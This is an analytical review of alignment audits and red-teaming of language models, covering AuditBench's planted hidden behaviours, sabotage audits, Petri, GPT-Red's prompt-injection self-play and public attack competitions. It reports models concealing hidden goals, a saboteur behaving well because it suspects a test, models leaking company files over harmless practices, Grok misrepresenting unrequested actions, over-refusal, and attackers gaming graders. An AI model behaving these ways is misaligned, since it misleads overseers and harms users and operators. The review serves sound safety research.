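For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. One kind of model gives nothing but praise to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

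The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document training, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model with the same name had displayed the behaviour, and it began to act as the documents described.

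Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated red team to draw out confessions and another model to rewrite the replies without them. They trained half the target models to imitate the rewritten replies and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. The KTO-trained models confessed less often.

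### What an auditing agent found

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
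|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of three sampling techniques, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
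| Changing the target's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three sampling techniques were useless when the agent had to write each input itself, but they became the best tools in the study when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. The second model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement came from the number and variety of the inputs, not from a more capable model. On its own, the agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

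A small open model could also write the varied inputs. But most APIs offer little beyond ordinary chat, so an outside auditor of a closed model may be unable to use any of the three techniques. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a second model that wrote ordinary chat messages in bulk, which would have been the most useful comparison for such an auditor.

How the researchers had trained the target mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had trained on documents and then imitated the rewritten replies. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Raw text with a second model succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on descriptions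 of its own behaviour can apparently be led to reproduce them, and a natural flaw probably comes with fewer such descriptions.

On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools made the results worse, and none improved them by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change the target's activations raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on both groups trained with KTO. This is mildly encouraging for auditors of closed models, who can't use these tools but would have gained little from them on the harder targets.

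The agent also misinterpreted some of the evidence it collected. One target grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier test conversations described this directly, but agents that read them mistook it for flattery. The success rates also don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none, because every target had a planted flaw and the agent could make ten guesses.

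### Pooling runs and reading transcripts

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three auditing agents built by Anthropic. The first, an investigator, tried to find the secret goal of a model trained to conceal it. Three of four human teams had already succeeded at this task. The agent succeeded in 13% of single runs. Its main weakness was fixing on an early theory, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

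Pooling helps because different runs get stuck on different theories. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of finding the right answer, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. But runs of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, and the combining agent still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

The 42% figure is a doubtful guide to other audits because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it was tested on. The agent also relied heavily on tools for reading the target's internal activations and searching its training data, which customers of a closed model don't have.

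The second agent comes closest to a standing challenger. It holds hundreds of conversations with a target in parallel, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with such a small sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A person also had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The third agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. An organisation could use an agent like this to turn one worrying conversation into a repeatable test.

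In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations based on about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

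The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had usually scored those conversations correctly, but its summary and the average scores obscured the evidence. For example, if a model scores 1 for misbehaviour in 20 conversations and averages 0.30 in the other 2,080, its overall average is 0.307, close to that of a harmless model that averages 0.30. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A standing auditor should do the same and pass its worst cases to a person, whatever the average.

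Catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and these saboteurs did not try to hide from the audit. The two benign models also had faults, and one gave a false report while acting as a monitor, but the researcher put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%. Automatically flagging any model that scored worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have caught all three saboteurs, but it would also have flagged both benign models.

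Anthropic uses Claude models for this auditing, so the auditor and its targets come from the same developer. The results can't show whether an unrelated open model would have found more or less misbehaviour.

### Picking the altered model of a pair

Auditing is easier when the auditor can compare the suspect model with a clean version. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) turned this into a game. One team prepared two nearly identical models, one of which had an undesired behaviour, and a second team had to identify that model and its behaviour. The auditors were people using various analysis tools, and no model, open or closed, acted as an auditor.

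The first two of the six rounds used image classifiers. In one, a small red triangle in the corner of a picture made the altered model label the picture a truck. The most successful method changed each image slightly in the direction that most confused the classifier, then compared how badly the two models did. It picked the altered model 82% of the time without a hint and every time with a hint that pointed to trucks, but it never revealed the triangle. Adding random noise to the images did little better than guessing, at 58%.

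This method did not carry over to language models, and the four rounds with them went less smoothly:

- In one round, the team had hidden private user data and secret instructions in the altered model's prompt. The auditors got the model to reveal the instructions without a hint.
- Another model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. The auditors saw at once that one of the pair had extra parameters attached, which gave away the altered model but not the behaviour. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, they noticed that this model preferred happy endings.
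- A third model slipped a brand of detergent into conversations about laundry, and the auditors found this with a few hints.
- The last model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The auditors discovered this only after very strong hints.

The language models had only 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each round had a single pair, so the game gives no reliable detection rate. It still shows why hints are useful. A comparison can establish that two models differ without revealing where to look for the harm, and ordinary benchmarks gave only weak signals in these rounds.

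An open challenger is a much worse reference than a twin because it differs from a closed production model in many harmless ways. The previous version of the production model is a closer match. Auditors can compare its saved answers, which also help catch regressions, with the new version's answers and focus on subjects where they have changed.

### Petri and audits of production models

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, including closed ones. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then writes the operator's instructions and the user's messages to the target model, and makes up the results when the target uses a tool. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other faults, and the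 researcher reads the worst cases.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. On a general measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about 0.15. GPT-4o, two Gemini 2.5 models and the open model Kimi K2 scored between 0.42 and 0.44. The faults Petri found included unprompted lying and undermining human oversight. These scores are useful for comparing models but not as failure rates, because they depend on how many of the scenarios invite misbehaviour.

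One set of scenarios put the target model to work in an invented company and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Several models tried to report the company to outsiders, some even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Leaking a company's documents over a harmless practice is clearly a failure, but it depended on the setting. The models had powerful tools and explicit permission to act alone, and they reported much less often without that permission. An operator whose chatbot can't send messages to outsiders would not need to fix this failure.

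Petri's output can also misdirect an investigation. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of Petri's conversations with each target, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of the runs it asked about Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help the agent identify a model that agreed with users who were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with them and 60 without. Running both kinds of audit separately and combining the findings would probably work better than either one alone.

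Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions and a second auditor. The two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 scenarios against every target, and three judge models from three developers scored the results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

This design could have shown whether a second developer's auditor finds different failures, but Anthropic published scores averaged over the two auditors. Comparing the two sets of transcripts would be enough to find out. Both auditors were closed models. According to a reference page on the tool, *Petri*, the audit of Claude Mythos Preview again used one Claude auditor and one from OpenAI.

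The third version of Petri separates the auditor from the target so that users can adapt each independently. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. *Inspect Petri* is now a joint project between Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. An organisation could use its own open model as the auditor, though it should first check that the model can sustain such a complicated role. In the jailbreak experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, one open attacker lost track of its role within ten turns.

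### Rare failures under ordinary prompts

Petri's scenarios are deliberately difficult. A few hundred conversations are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in 100,000, but a busy service may produce that fault every day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* calls this difference in scale a major problem for safety tests.

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Transluce used reinforcement learning to train investigator models to write realistic, everyday requests that bring out a behaviour the researcher has described in words. Since the behaviour may never occur in early attempts, Transluce rewarded progress with the propensity bound, a minimum estimate of how often and how strongly the target's replies fit the description. Burzyński and colleagues later used the same bound for jailbreaks. The search found models encouraging self-harm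 in reply to ordinary-looking messages, a fault that nobody had planted.

Of these audits, Transluce's comes closest to using an open model as the challenger, because Transluce trained its investigators' parameters. Its targets were also open models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The operator of a closed production system could only try prompts found on open models, and these may not transfer because a rare fault may occur in only one model.

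Pernice and Aranguri offer a way to estimate how common a known fault is from fewer samples. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself, in which the fault is frequent, and work back to the rate in the original. On the small open model Qwen 3 4B, this took a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. The developer of a closed model often has a less safe version from an earlier stage of training, but customers don't.

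### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some external safeguards, so the results describe the models rather than the products. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model, though both found faults.

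Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model except o3 showed some flattery. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, says that o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But o3 also often refused requests, even fairly harmless ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

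OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused as many as 70% and were often wrong when they answered. o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements. The Claude models were harder than o3 and o4-mini to turn against their operator's instructions, but easier to jailbreak. In one jailbreak test, the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared after OpenAI accounted for its automated judge's mistakes.

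Without a list of what each company knew beforehand, nobody can count the failures that only the other company found. OpenAI wrote that it had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found largely matched problems it was working on. It credited Anthropic with unusual scenarios, including whistleblowing and spiritual conversations, that its usual benchmarks didn't cover.

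The exercise also does not isolate the effect of organisational independence, because the test questions, the software, the judges and, in Anthropic's automated audits, the auditor model changed along with the company. Any of these changes may have produced the benefit. However, an outside company has less reason to keep quiet about a bad result, and both halves of the exercise were made public, which has some value even if the developer already knew of the fault.

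Some of the borrowed tests were also a poor fit. In one, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had designed to exploit particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because the conversations had not been designed to target Claude's weaknesses. An organisation that only replays another developer's tests may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the tested model is.

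The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Petri retains part of the idea, and now uses an OpenAI model alongside Anthropic's own to audit Claude. The OpenAI model is also closed, and none of these audits used an open model to audit a closed one.

### Targets that recognise a test

A capable model can often tell when it is being tested, and may then behave better than usual. For example, when one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs received an unauthorised order to release a model, it wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage, that the situation might be a trap, and that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then refused, so an auditor who saw only the final reply would have recorded good behaviour.

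If a target misbehaves at a rate *m* when it takes a situation as real, and never when it recognises a test, an audit will measure

*m* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the share of tests that it recognises. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time but recognises 80% of tests will appear to misbehave 2% of the time. Correcting for this is difficult because *e* is unknown. Auditors can count the cases in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without writing so.

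For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to include more believable detail and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible move before the target sees it. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced explicit mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The rewriting alone reduced them by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. Some clues have to stay because the scenario needs them. For example, a scenario that tests whether the target misuses power has to give it some.

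Most targets misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the more realistic scenarios buried the temptation among routine material, where some targets overlooked it. A change in the failure count can thus come from the scenario as well as from the target's behaviour.

Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri, runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product. This makes the audits more convincing, though a target shown an audit beside a genuine conversation still usually identifies the genuine one. An operator has an advantage over an outside laboratory because it already has the production system's real instructions and tools. If its privacy rules allow, it can also let its challenger continue from copies of real conversations.

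### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of. Success in *AuditBench* depended so much on how the researchers had planted and concealed the flaw that no single detection rate can apply to production models.

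Audits have also found faults that nobody planted, which is some evidence in the other direction. Before Claude 4's release, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several odd behaviours in the model, including a drift into blissful spiritual talk. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as agents in experiments.

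*AuditBench* also contained an unintended flaw. A scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found that in about 20% of them, the target finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced the flaw to an error in the training data, corrected the data and retrained the models. The scan also flagged other strange behaviours, but none recurred in as many as 1% of about 17,000 repeat attempts. The confirmed flaw was common, so finding it is little evidence that an audit would catch a rare one.

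Planted flaws are most useful for choosing between auditors. An organisation can download the *AuditBench* models and measure how many flaws its open challenger finds, including any that a closed auditor misses. The test should include the transcript-trained models that also underwent KTO training, since a challenger that succeeds only on easier models may be exploiting the way the researchers planted the flaws. Adding a few unaltered models would measure how often the challenger reports a planted flaw where there is none.

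An organisation can also plant a flaw in a test copy of its production system without retraining the model. Someone outside the audit team adds a secret instruction, such as one to recommend a particular brand, and the team checks whether the challenger reports it. In Balappanawar and colleagues' game, hidden instructions were easier to expose than trained behaviour, so a challenger that fails this test is unlikely to find anything subtler.

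## Red teams in continuous operation

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the best-documented example of an attacker that a company runs continuously against its own models. But it is a closed model, and it started as a copy of GPT-5.5, a member of the family it attacks. Its results therefore suggest what a continuously running attacker can do, but not whether an open or unrelated one would do as well.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

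*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching a company's files. The software pauses the defender partway through and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. The attacker tests draft attacks on the defender and then submits a final one, which the software inserts before the defender resumes. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so the defender can't succeed by refusing to do anything.

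The training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production GPT model, which made it the largest safety training run anyone had published. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. One early version trained against nine fixed defenders. The attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had tailored them to particular models.

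GPT-Red can alter only what an outsider could plausibly control, either one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It can't change the user's own instruction files. Programs and other models check each attack, and invalid attacks earn no reward. For jailbreaks, these checks also reject conversations that don't resemble a real user's, and requests that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a change such as a translation. These rules remove several kinds of false failure before they reach a reviewer, and anyone training an open model for red-teaming could copy the rules.

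In other ways, GPT-Red had better access than an outsider would. After trying a draft, it was sometimes shown everything the defender did in response, and often the defender's token probabilities as well. Customers of a closed model usually get much less.

### Results against people and an untrained model

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They removed the human attacks, had models write new ones, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

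The 13% probably describes a typical human attack rather than everything the contestants found. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by the competition's organisers, reports that the contestants together broke even the best-defended of 13 models in 35% of its scenarios, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share. OpenAI also used its own copy of the competition, which may not have included every scenario. GPT-Red may still have outperformed all the contestants combined, but probably by less than 84 to 13.

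Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or types of attack. The rules can also favour one side when human and automated attackers are compared. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), automated attackers only had to get an agent to carry out the attack, while human contestants also had to get it to finish the user's task.

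A second test used ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each ran through the tasks three times and could use what they learned on one task in the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. With ten tasks, the difference is only a few successes. Still, the result suggests that an operator with a poorly defended system could start with an untrained attacker and pay for training only when that attacker stops finding anything.

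GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent, built by another company, Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. These were real failures, since they happened in a production system and would have cost somebody money. An outside attacker would rarely have such an accurate simulation to practise on, but an operator testing its own agent could build one.

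Wallace and colleagues also tested a strong model with no special training as the attacker. For the same number of queries, revising an attack after each reply worked better than making independent attempts, especially when many queries were allowed. Hu and colleagues found the opposite with an open model of 7 billion parameters. An organisation with a small attacker model should therefore try both methods before building elaborate software for revising attacks.

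### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its previous few models. On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6, even without the filters of a finished product. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, in which the user's own message is meant to override the operator's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability, and its tests for needless refusal suggested that the model had not become safer just by refusing more.

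Another test gave worse results. The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and one type of task, agentic coding. GPT-5.6's resistance on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the apparent failures were grading errors, but an operator who had seen only the "below 4%" figure would have expected far fewer failures.

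Grading went wrong in more than one way. When the researchers replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, only one seemed to succeed, and a person who checked it found that the judge had graded it incorrectly. During training, attackers also learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one published example, the operator's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the checking program counted any reply in Chinese as a violation.

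GPT-Red's low success rate is also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because GPT-Red had less training on them, as well as on images and long conversations. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks separately. According to its safety report for GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. It also promised to run automated red teaming continuously after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks that people report. This is close to the cycle a standing challenger would follow, except that OpenAI controls every part of it.

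### Other standing programmes

The table compares GPT-Red with three other programmes.

| Programme | Who owns the attacker | Who owns the targets | How often it runs | Published repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | OpenAI | OpenAI, and Andon Labs for the vending machine | With each new model | GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks; new vending-machine safeguards being tested |
| Google's automated attacks | Google | Google | Continuously, on past, current and future Gemini models | Gemini 2.5 trained on successful attacks |
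| Public competition | Nobody; the contestants are people | Nine developers | Six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 | None listed, but developers receive the attacks on their own models |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan, a security company | The developers it ranks | With each new release | None listed |

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's programme, which is older than GPT-Red. Several automated methods attacked Gemini while it worked as an agent with access to private data, and adapted their attacks to its replies. Some defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacks could adapt. The two programmes are not entirely independent evidence, because two of GPT-Red's researchers, Choquette-Choo and Nasr, had also worked on Google's.

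In the public competition, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because contestants saw the whole conversation beforehand and the organisers had asked developers to turn off their filters.

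Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. However, the 8,648 successes include many near-duplicates. One group of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The competition also showed that attacks found on an open model can fail when replayed on a closed one. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Replaying only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have found no failures in Opus 4.5, though contestants had broken it in 13 scenarios. The result is less discouraging for a trained attacker that keeps learning, because it can write new inputs for each target.

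Each developer receives the attacks on its own models and on the open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, receive all the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the agency will use the data to improve its own tests and advise on later competitions. Developers therefore have the data they need to fix their models, but the organisers have not published a list of any resulting fixes.

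Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has since expanded the programme. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists the six rounds and describes a three-week bug bounty on production agents, including the software around the model. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

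Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December. It covers 17 benchmarks, including ones for prompt injection, cheating on tasks and help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reported failures are real.

The number of attempts also strongly affects these figures. In Gray Swan's November contest, people broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate of the 24 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 94.3% for the same model on the tracker's prompt-injection test, which allowed 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 84% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain most of the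 difference.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Its products include an attacking model trained on strategies from its contests, according to the company's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, in its safety tests of Claude Opus 4.8. This is probably the closest commercial equivalent of an independent challenger, since one company's attacker tests another company's closed model. But the customer buys the attacker as a service and can't keep its own copy running, the way it could with an open model.

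### Finding what the in-house attacker missed

GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red is no longer a very demanding test. An attacker that played no part in that training should better indicate how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Yin and colleagues' open attacker found working attacks on all three GPT-5.6 models, though far fewer on Sol than on Terra or Luna. A small outside attacker can evidently still find working injections against a model family that one of the largest in-house efforts helped protect.

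This doesn't prove that GPT-Red missed those weaknesses. The two attackers worked on different scenarios, and OpenAI's announcement gives results for Sol but not for Terra or Luna. OpenAI may also have known about some of the failures and released the models anyway. OpenAI could settle the question without releasing GPT-Red by running it on Yin and colleagues' cases, with the same number of attempts, and counting the confirmed failures that only the open attacker found. Nobody has published such a comparison.

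The results for Gemini are similarly suggestive. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist the company's automated attacks, yet contestants in the public competition broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted. Attacks succeeded most often when the model operated a computer through screenshots (16.2% of attempts, compared with 8.9% when it used other tools). Google may have known about these failures too, and its filters could have stopped some of the attacks in a finished product. In any case, the attackers were people, not open models.

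Later Gemini models resisted attacks better. When the organisers replayed their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's prompt-injection test. But PromptArmor, a security company, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to make this claim, but a tester with different scenarios could plausibly find new failures.

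The clearest case of an outsider beating an earlier test again involves a human attacker. Anthropic commissioned a firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). The firm's 720 runs would have put the failure rate below about 0.4% if they had been independent and typical of all attacks, but Rehberger's attack was nothing like the ones the firm had tried.

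An outside attacker therefore seems most useful when it tests what the in-house attacker does not. An operator could look for failures involving its own documents, tools and business rules, which the model's developer never sees. Jailbreaks and long conversations may also be worth testing, since GPT-Red had little training on them. An organisation that only repeats the developer's tests with a smaller model should expect to find less.

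### Permission and access

An outsider who runs thousands of attacks on a commercial model looks much like a malicious user. Developers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and developers may suspend accounts that make them. If an operator uses the same account for testing and customer service, a suspension could shut down both. Using a separate account and getting the developer's written permission first is safer. The permission should also cover training, because developers often restrict the use of their models' replies to build other models, and this restriction could apply to an open attacker model that learns from those replies.

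In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules, and that they protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. They argued that special access programmes are not enough, because the developer chooses who takes part. Such a promise would remove much of the risk for a standing challenger, but it could not bind a public prosecutor or a third party whose data the tester exposed.

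The target may also change during the test. In August 2026, OpenAI published an update on the version of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, with new sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Because OpenAI announced this change, testers knew to repeat their work. But a provider can change a filter or setting without telling anyone. An operator can detect such changes by running the same few hundred inputs every day. If the provider offers a dated version of the model, the operator can also test that version alongside the current one.

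Access to a closed model can influence what testers are willing to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has a standard, AEF-1, that requires its evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard can't address the influence of future access. A tester who expects to need a developer's cooperation next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight.

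Funding can create the same pressure. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of the lab's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. Its policy forbids funders from controlling what it publishes. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account but doesn't remove it.

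An open challenger helps with only part of this problem. Nobody can take back its weights once an organisation has downloaded them, but the target's developer can still close the organisation's account. An operator that pays the developer a lot of money is in a stronger position than an academic with a small research account, though it may be less inclined to publish what it finds.

### Reporting a failure

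An operator that finds a fault in a closed model can't retrain the model, but it can report the fault to the developer. While it waits, it can block the input, remove a tool or require a person to approve the risky action. The report should include what the developer needs to reproduce the failure, including the model version, the operator's instructions, the number of attempts and the model's full reply. The operator should add its temporary fix to the regular tests and keep the attack private until the developer has had time to respond.

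Reporting a flaw to one developer may not be enough. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other companies' models about half the time or more, so a report sent only to Anthropic would have left many users of those models exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, wider disclosure programmes and a shared system for sending reports to every developer affected. The competition already does some of this by giving its full data to two government institutes.

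OpenAI followed the same practice when its attacker broke someone else's system. It disclosed the vending-machine failures, and new safeguards were being tested by July. It has not published the results, so it is unclear whether the safeguards worked.

### Whether to release a strong attacker

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use its capabilities. Transluce released code for its automated investigators. The large differences in cost and strength between the two systems help reconcile these decisions.

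Small attacker models are cheap to train, so a determined criminal could build one without someone else's code. Withholding such code would mostly hurt small operators, who have the most to gain from a ready-made tool. GPT-Red, however, took a frontier company's computing budget to build. Few criminal groups could build anything like it, and releasing it would save them the expense.

Releasing GPT-Red also can't be undone. Its attacks now mostly fail against GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red broke nearly every earlier model it faced, and businesses often keep using older models for a long time. OpenAI has not published results for GPT-Red against other companies' models, so outsiders can't judge how much damage a release might do there.

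Keeping GPT-Red private also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check the 84% figure, look for types of failure that GPT-Red never finds, or use it to test a rival's product. A developer that grades its new models with a private attacker asks the public to trust both the attacker and the grading.

There are options between full release and secrecy. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software without the main collection of attacks, along with 95 attacks on an open model that had failed on every closed one. They run the full set for other researchers on request. OpenAI could similarly let approved testers submit a system for GPT-Red to attack and receive the results without getting GPT-Red. Outsiders could then make the missing comparison between GPT-Red and an open challenger, though they would have to show OpenAI how their systems work.

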